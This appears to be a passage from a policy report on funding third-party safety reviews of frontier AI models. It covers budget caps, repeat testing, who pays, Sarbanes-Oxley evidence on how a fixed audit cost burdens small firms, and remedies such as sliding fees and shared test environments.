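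1. Need: the work could change a finding or a decision, and nothing cheaper would do.
2. Proportion to risk: the cost makes sense given the harm that the review might prevent and the size of the developer.
3. Market rates: the price is close to what other customers pay for similar work. The FCA can use a tender to find out, while the Justice Department caps hourly rates.
4. An agreed budget: the reviewer estimates the cost in advance and has to justify going over it.
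5. Itemized bills: the reviewer lists hours, tokens and equipment separately, so that someone can check them.
6. An appeal that does not stop the work: the developer pays on time, and an independent adjudicator can order a refund later.

The FCA's contract rules keep a review going during a dispute but don't provide an adjudicator. The Justice Department can settle disputes, but it is not neutral, because it ordered the review and approved the budget. An AI law would need to create its own appeal process.

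Market rates can also be a poor test of reasonable cost. In Gujarat, the market price of an audit was too low to pay for a proper one. In AI, developers compete for the same specialists that reviews need, which pushes rates up. If officials capped hourly rates well below what developers pay their own staff, some reviewers would leave for better-paid jobs.

### A request for ten times more compute

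In the illustrative yearly bill for one developer, the reviewer gives each model 20 very hard tasks and runs each task five times. Each run uses 500 million tokens and costs $500 at list price, so the 100 runs cost $50,000 per model. If a model fails most of the tasks and the reviewer asks for ten times as many tokens per run, the new tests would cost $500,000.

Whether the reviewer needs a larger budget depends on the results so far. If the model has already carried out a dangerous attack, a larger budget adds little to that finding. If the model's success rate was still rising when the budget ran out, as AISI has found with cyber tasks, its failures are poor evidence that it is safe. The reviewer should therefore show how the success rate changed as the budget increased.

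Each of the longer runs would cost $5,000. A criminal group could easily spend that much on one attack, so the test would be proportionate to a realistic threat. Runs that cost $5 million each would be harder to justify for testing what petty criminals could do, but might be reasonable for testing what a hostile state could do.

At the 5% marginal cost assumed earlier, a developer with idle chips might pay only $25,000 of the $500,000, so the itemized bill should list tokens as well as dollars.

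The reviewer could also divide the work into phases, as US monitors must. It might first rerun five of the 20 tasks for $125,000. If the model solved more of them, or came much closer, the reviewer could rerun the other 15 for $375,000. If nothing changed, it would have a good reason to stop. Similarly, when Ofcom orders companies to test their own systems, it does not expect to require open-ended tests and limits their length to what is necessary and proportionate.

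### A simulated network that other developers could use

Suppose a reviewer wants to build a simulated corporate network for $2 million to test whether a model can break into it. The reviewer should first show that no existing network is adequate, perhaps because current models can already break into the available ones. Ofcom generally expects to use a company's own test environment if one is available. Using the developer's own environment would save money in an AI review too, but the developer could train its next model on it.

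If the network is necessary, the next question is how much of it the first developer should pay for. Charging the full $2 million would be unfair if four other developers later used it for free, but charging a fifth, or $400,000, would leave the reviewer $1.6 million short if no other developer used it.

Rebates would solve part of this problem. The first developer would pay $2 million. A second developer would pay it $1 million, so each would have paid half. A third would pay $333,333 to each of the first two, and so on. Once five developers had used the network, each would have paid $400,000. The contract would need to record who had paid what, or the reviewer could sell the same network at full price several times.

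The first developer would still bear the risk that no other customers appeared, which could be a serious burden for a small company. A public fund could take on that risk by paying the $1.6 million upfront and recovering it from later users. The regulator could also buy the network directly, much as the FCA may hire a reviewer itself when one report covers several firms.

Market rates are hard to establish for something nobody has built before. The regulator could ask several builders for quotes or compare the price with earlier projects. The EU's €2 million budget for cyberattack evaluations covers other services as well as building tests, so a reviewer that asked for $2 million for a single network would have to explain why the network alone costs about as much.

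### A second team to repeat a finding

Suppose a reviewer finds that a new model can carry out a serious cyberattack, and the regulator is considering a delay that would cost the developer $20 million. A second team could repeat the 100 runs for $86,000, which covers $50,000 for the runs and six person-weeks of work at $6,000 a week. If there is a 5% chance that the finding is wrong and the second team would discover this, the repeat saves the developer $1 million on average, so it easily passes the tests of need and proportion.

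A second team would be wasteful for a simple finding, such as a missing signature on an approval record, because the regulator could check the record in a few minutes.

Developers have good reason to ask for a repeat of a critical finding, but little reason to question a favorable one. If only developers could request repeats, reviewers' mistakes in their favor would go uncorrected. The regulator should therefore be able to order repeats too, and should choose some favorable findings at random to be repeated.

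The reason for the repeat should determine who pays:

- If the regulator is checking the reviewer's work, the cost belongs in the levy or the regulator's budget, because the developer has done nothing to cause it.
- If the developer disputes a finding, it should pay for the repeat and get its money back if the second team disagrees with the first.
- If the regulator wants to know whether the developer has fixed a problem, the developer should pay. Ofcom gives this as an example of when it might rerun a test.

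Making the first reviewer pay when the second team disagrees would be a mistake. A reviewer facing this risk would avoid critical findings that were hard to prove, because developers would be most likely to challenge those.

### Low caps and open budgets

A cap can save a developer a small amount of money and greatly reduce the chance that a reviewer finds a problem. Suppose each run costs $500 and has an independent 2% chance of revealing a dangerous ability. After n runs, the chance that the reviewer has seen the ability at least once is 1 − 0.98^n.

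| Testing budget | Runs | Chance of finding the ability |
|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 20 | 33% |
| $50,000 | 100 | 87% |
| $115,000 | 230 | 99% |
| $500,000 | 1,000 | More than 99.9% |

If a developer negotiated the budget down from $50,000 to $10,000, the reviewer would probably miss the ability. The developer could then publish a favorable report without having interfered with any of the tests.

An open budget wastes money at the high end of the table. Raising the budget from $115,000 to $500,000 pays for 770 more runs but adds less than one percentage point to the chance of finding the ability. A reviewer that earns a margin on each run would still profit from the extra runs. Even a reviewer with no profit motive may order too much when somebody else is paying. METR's team, for example, used free credits to produce more analysis than it could read.

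A developer can also make a reasonable cap too low by wasting the reviewer's time. The illustrative bill allows $900,000 for 150 person-weeks. If slow answers and missing records used up a third of that time, the reviewer would have only 100 weeks left for the review. The developer should therefore pay separately, outside the cap, for time lost through its delays. The FCA already treats a firm's poor records as a reason to make it pay for outside help.

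A reserve would let a reviewer follow up an unexpected, worrying result immediately, before the developer could deactivate the model or argue that the money had run out. For example, the law could let a reviewer exceed an agreed budget of $1.84 million by up to 20%, or $368,000, without prior approval, as long as it explained the spending afterwards. Any spending beyond that would need the adjudicator's approval.

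## Sarbanes-Oxley audits: how a fixed review cost falls on smaller firms

Even a reasonably priced $1.84 million review can take a far larger share of a small developer's income than of a large one's. The best evidence on how such a difference affects companies comes from American accounting law. Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 after frauds at Enron and WorldCom. Section 404 requires listed companies to have their internal controls over financial reporting checked. These are procedures that prevent errors and fraud in the accounts, such as barring the employee who approves a payment from also recording it.

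### The duty and its exemptions

Section 404(a) requires a company's managers to assess its controls every year. Section 404(b) also requires an outside auditor to test the controls and give an opinion on them. The company hires and pays the auditor, as a developer will in Illinois.

Every listed company has to do the first assessment, but small companies do not need the auditor's opinion. The size test uses public float, the market value of the shares that outsiders hold. Companies with a float of at least $75 million had to comply from 2004. The SEC, the federal agency that regulates listed companies, kept postponing the deadline for smaller companies until Congress permanently exempted them in 2010.

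GAO's *Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (2025) describes two later extensions of the exemption. In 2012, Congress exempted "emerging growth companies" for up to five years. Their revenue limit is now $1.235 billion. In 2020, the SEC exempted companies with less than $100 million in revenue and a float below $700 million. That change mainly helped businesses such as biotechnology firms, which, like many AI start-ups, can spend years developing a product before they sell anything.

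In May 2026, the SEC proposed requiring the auditor's opinion only from companies with a float of at least $2 billion and five years of public reporting. This would exempt another 1,596 companies, about 60% of those now covered. The companies still covered would be only a fifth of the total, but they hold 93.5% of the market's public float. University of Miami law professor Georgiev (2026) objects that Congress designed the exemption for emerging companies as a temporary on-ramp, and that the proposal would make it a permanent default for most companies.

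### Companies on either side of the line

Iliev (2010), in *The Effect of SOX Section 404*, used the $75 million threshold as a natural experiment. Companies just above and just below it are alike in most ways, but in 2004 only those above it had to comply, so a sharp difference between the two groups is probably an effect of the rule.

Section 404 raised audit fees by 86%. The increase was about $528,000 for the average company in the comparison, which had a market value of about $135 million. The extra fee alone equaled 0.4% of that value in one year. Companies that complied reported their earnings more conservatively, as Congress had intended, but Iliev found that, on balance, compliance reduced the market value of small firms.

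Investors evidently expected the rule to cost these companies more than it would earn them. Their share prices would not reflect benefits to people who owned no shares, such as greater trust in other companies' accounts. The fee increase was also measured in the first year, when auditors were still learning the job and companies were documenting their controls for the first time.

### Companies that stayed small

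A threshold can also affect companies that never pay for the review. Gao, Wu and Zimmerman (2009), in *Unintended Consequences of Granting Small Firms Exemptions from Securities Regulation*, compared companies already subject to the rule that had market values below $150 million to companies that the SEC had allowed to comply later. They also checked whether the differences between the groups had existed before the Act.

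Companies below the $75 million float threshold began to invest less in equipment and acquisitions. They paid more cash to shareholders and reduced the number of shares held by outsiders, both of which lower the float. Because the SEC's test used the share price on the last day of the second financial quarter, these companies also released more bad news and reported lower earnings in that quarter. The pattern was weaker among companies further below the threshold. Gao and colleagues could not tell whether managers were saving shareholders money or protecting their own control of the company.

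Dharmapala (2016), in *Estimating the Compliance Costs of Sarbox Section 404(B)*, looked for the same behavior in the number of companies at each size. He estimated that, without the rule, there would have been 1,334 yearly reports of a float between $66 million and $75 million. He found 257 more, an excess of 19%, and no excess before the Act. With some further assumptions, this implies that companies near the threshold expected compliance to cost them about $6 million each in future years, net of any benefits.

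The SEC cites later work by Dharmapala that found the excess in 2003–2009 but almost none in 2010–2015. Regulators simplified the audit standard in 2007, which may explain the decline. The SEC also cites a study by Ewens and colleagues that did find companies gathering below three size thresholds between 1992 and 2018, mostly by borrowing instead of selling shares. But it attributes only a small part of the fall in the number of listed companies to regulatory costs.

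### What the audits achieved

From 2021 to 2024, managers reported ineffective controls at 42% of companies in the SEC's smallest size class, 16% in the middle class and 5% in the largest. This gap doesn't measure the effect of the audit, because small companies also have fewer accountants. The gap in actual errors was much narrower. Excluding emerging growth companies, 5.4% of the smallest class and 4.8% of the middle class had to correct a material error in a year's accounts.

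The 2020 exemption allows a better comparison. In a working paper cited by the SEC, McCallen and colleagues found no significant decline in controls or reporting quality at the newly exempt companies. But the SEC also cites research on companies that disclosed weak controls and later received a clean opinion from their auditor. The annual return that investors demanded from these companies fell by an average of 1.51 percentage points. For a company with $100 million in shares, that is worth about $1.5 million a year, although some of the gain must come from repairing the controls rather than from the audit.

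Auditors also missed many weak controls. GAO describes a 2023 study of companies that later had to correct their accounts. Auditors had warned of weak controls at 34% of them and had given the other 66% a favorable opinion.

Fewer than 6% of exempt companies bought the audit voluntarily in 2024, so most thought it cost more than it was worth to them. The SEC cautions that companies may ignore benefits to outsiders, such as greater confidence in the market. This concern is stronger for AI reviews, because most of the people a catastrophe would harm are neither the developer's shareholders nor its customers.

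### Recent costs and the market for auditors

GAO examined 98 companies and found that audit fees rose by a median of $219,000, or 13%, in the year a company lost its exemption. Fees had already risen by $80,000 the year before, partly because some companies paid their auditor for a trial run. These increases are well below the one Iliev found for 2004, but the sample was too small to represent all listed companies.

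Companies also spend money on their own staff and software. In a 2023 survey by the consultancy Protiviti, cited by GAO, companies with $1 billion to $10 billion in revenue spent an average of $1 million to $1.3 million on this internal work, and those above $10 billion spent about $1.8 million. At those averages, a company with $2 billion in revenue might spend 0.06% of it on internal work, and one with $20 billion would spend 0.009%.

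An older GAO comparison, reported by Fox News, shows a similar pattern. Companies worth $75 million or less paid a median of $1.14 in audit fees per $100 of revenue, while those worth more than $1 billion paid 13 cents. Most of the small companies did not yet have to comply with section 404, so much of the gap came from the fixed cost of an ordinary audit rather than section 404 compliance.

Costs can also grow after the first years. One company director told GAO that auditors spent 3,000 hours testing controls in 2012 and 8,000 in 2024, while the fee rose from about $900,000 to $3 million. The director blamed the federal board that inspects auditors, but the board replied that its standard had not changed since 2007. AI reviewers who expect an inspector to check their files may likewise do extra work to protect themselves, at their clients' expense.

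PwC, EY, Deloitte and KPMG collected 69% of the $18.7 billion in audit fees that SEC-registered companies paid in the 2025 financial year, according to Ideagen's *Audit fee trends 2026* (2026). Their share has stayed close to 70% through two decades of steady demand. Ideagen's *Who audits public companies 2026* (2026) reports that the four firms audit about 90% of the largest class of listed companies but a much smaller share of the rest. These figures begin after section 404 took effect, so they cannot show whether it helped the big firms at the start.

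The rule also raised prices for organizations it did not cover. Chicago Booth's *How Sarbanes-Oxley Led to Pricier Audits for Everyone* explains that listed companies suddenly needed more audit work, but the supply of auditors could not grow quickly. Fee increases for nonprofits more than doubled, and private companies used audited or similarly checked accounts 12% less when borrowing from banks. Auditors adapted by specializing, and within five years the concentration of the nonprofit audit market had fallen by more than half. AI reviewers are even scarcer, so a mandate aimed at the largest developers could raise prices in its first years for small developers that want a voluntary review.

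### The burden formula

The burden of a review is its cost as a share of the developer's revenue:

burden = (fixed cost + variable cost) ÷ revenue

If the evaluation environment, the human baselines and half of the reviewer's staff are fixed costs, they account for $890,000 of the illustrative yearly bill for four models. The other $950,000 varies with the number of models, at $237,500 each. A developer that releases one model a year would pay about $1.13 million, which is 61% of the bill for four.

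The table shows both costs as a share of revenue for a developer exactly at each legal threshold, or as a share of spending where the law uses spending. The federal figures are yearly averages because the FRONTIER Act counts revenue and spending over three years.

| Developer | Annual revenue or spending | One model | Four models |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, "large", by revenue | $16.7 million | 6.8% | 11% |
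| California's AB 1, by research spending | $100 million | 1.1% | 1.8% |
| FRONTIER Act, "large", by AI spending | $333 million | 0.34% | 0.55% |
| Illinois, by revenue | $500 million | 0.23% | 0.37% |
| FRONTIER Act, "very large", by revenue | $1.67 billion | 0.07% | 0.11% |
| A developer with $20 billion in revenue | $20 billion | 0.006% | 0.009% |

If each has four models reviewed, a developer at the Illinois threshold spends 40 times as large a share of its revenue on reviews as a developer with $20 billion in revenue. The smaller developer's share is still less than half a percent.

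The 11% figure is misleading because a company in the federal "large" class must also spend heavily on AI. It would also need only the compliance audit, which should cost much less than this bill.

### Do review mandates entrench the largest developers?

Critics of AI regulation often argue that it protects leading companies. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (2026) notes that compliance costs can reinforce concentration, citing earlier work by Engler, though it does not measure the effect. It also gives a safety reason to care about concentration. If customers cannot easily switch to another AI supplier, the supplier loses less business when monitoring reveals a problem, and so has less reason to fix it. A review requirement that drove out rivals could therefore weaken the remaining suppliers' incentive to fix the problems that reviews find.

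Companies just over a threshold have the clearest reason to complain. In Illinois, a developer needs no audit at $499 million in revenue but could have to pay the full cost of one at $501 million. If the larger company keeps 10 cents of profit from each extra dollar of sales, it needs another $18.4 million in sales to recover $1.84 million. A company near the threshold might delay invoices until January to stay under it, much as small listed companies held back good news. However, few AI developers are likely to stay near the threshold for long, because one that doubles its sales each year can jump from $300 million to $600 million.

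Developers can control the size of a training run more precisely than their revenue. A company could stop just short of 10^26 operations and avoid the duty, though its model would be somewhat weaker.

Open-weight developers have a different problem, because cloud companies can download their models and sell access without sharing the income or the cost of the review. A developer that spends $400 million a year and earns $20 million would pay 9.2% of its revenue for the four-model bill, though only 0.46% of its spending. The review might also cost more, because users can train away an open model's safeguards and a reviewer should test a modified version too. If that doubled the agent tests, it would add $360,000. Outsiders can test the model cheaply after its release, but the developer can't withdraw it by then.

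A delay may cost a small company more than the review fee. Holding up a model that would earn $100 million a year for four weeks postpones about $7.7 million in sales, over four times the yearly bill. A start-up may have nothing else to sell during the wait, while a large developer can keep selling its other models.

The main reply is that the thresholds already exempt most companies. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), by experts Governor Newsom convened, explains that thresholds often spare some companies a heavy burden to encourage innovation, and focus regulators' attention on the companies that need it most. The companies still covered are worth much more than those Iliev studied. A developer with $500 million in revenue might be worth $5 billion, ten times its revenue. The review bill for four models would then equal 0.04% of its value, about a tenth of the share that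 the extra audit fee took from a small listed company.

Training a frontier model also costs far more than reviewing it. If a rented processor completes 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour, a training run of 10^26 operations would take about 69 million processor-hours and cost $139 million, before salaries and failed experiments. The review bill for one model would add 0.8% to that. A company that can raise enough money to train the model will rarely fail because it can't pay for the review.

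This reply weakens as compute thresholds fall. At the same prices, a training run of 10^25 operations, the threshold in California's AB 1, costs about $14 million, and reviewing one model adds 8%. AB 1 limits the burden on small laboratories by covering only companies that spend more than $100 million a year on research. The same threshold without a spending test would burden them seriously. Cheaper processors would have the same effect under any law whose only threshold is compute.

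At the thresholds set by Illinois and the FRONTIER Act, the review fee is unlikely to protect leading firms from smaller rivals. Delays and a shortage of reviewers are more plausible threats to those rivals, and lower fees would not fix either problem.

### Remedies for smaller developers

#### Exemptions and lighter reviews

An exemption removes both the cost and the review. The SEC can propose to exempt four fifths of companies and still cover almost all of the market's value, because investors' losses depend largely on how much money is at stake. The danger from an AI model does not depend on its developer's sales in the same way. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* points out that risks vary continuously while a threshold is a sharp cutoff. The threshold also has to be based on something officials can measure.

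A temporary exemption like the one for emerging growth companies would work badly for AI, because a start-up could train several generations of models in five years. Brundage and colleagues suggest setting thresholds that each require a different depth of audit. For example, a law could require only a $300,000 audit from developers with $100 million to $500 million in revenue. Each developer would still be audited, at a cost of between 0.06% and 0.3% of its revenue.

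#### Sliding fees

A fee that rises gradually with revenue removes the reason to stay below the revenue threshold. Suppose a developer pays 0.5% of its revenue above $500 million, up to the $1.84 million cost of reviewing its four models. It would pay $5,000 at $501 million in revenue, $500,000 at $600 million, and the full cost from $868 million.

Someone has to pay the difference. If a developer with $20 billion in revenue covered the $1.34 million shortfall for the company with $600 million in revenue, the larger developer's burden would rise from 0.009% to 0.016% of revenue. It could easily afford the increase, but in California it could challenge the charge under Proposition 26. The payment should go through a central pool so that reviewers don't earn less from small developers and therefore give them less attention.

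#### Shared environments and public compute

Sharing saves each developer the same amount, so it helps small developers most relative to their income. If the evaluation environment were not shared, the yearly burden at the Illinois threshold would rise from 0.37% to 0.53% of income. If the same five developers also shared the human baselines, each would save another $192,000. This works only if the same tasks suit all five and stay secret.

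Free public computing would save less. A small developer that rents its processors might spend $150,000 on tokens for the review, about a tenth of its bill under the earlier assumptions about marginal cost. Public processors could save at most that amount, and they would suit released open-weight models better than unreleased models, which developers want to keep secret.

#### One review for several jurisdictions

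Duplicate reviews could cost more than any of these remedies save. If three jurisdictions each required a separate review, a developer would pay $5.52 million a year, or 1.1% of revenue at the Illinois threshold. If all three accepted the same review and two of them each required a $100,000 supplement on local rules, the developer would pay $2.04 million, or 0.41%. Sharing one review would also require fewer reviewers, who are scarce, and cause less delay.

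GAO explains that under Section 404, auditors must combine the audit of a company's controls with the audit of its accounts, so that one set of tests can serve both. Illinois and California can accept some equivalent reviews, but each state decides what counts as equivalent.

Developers might get their review wherever the rules are weakest and use it everywhere. Jurisdictions could prevent this by agreeing on a minimum scope, a minimum computing budget and common rules on who may choose and pay the reviewer. Each jurisdiction could still order extra tests if a report left out something its own law requires.
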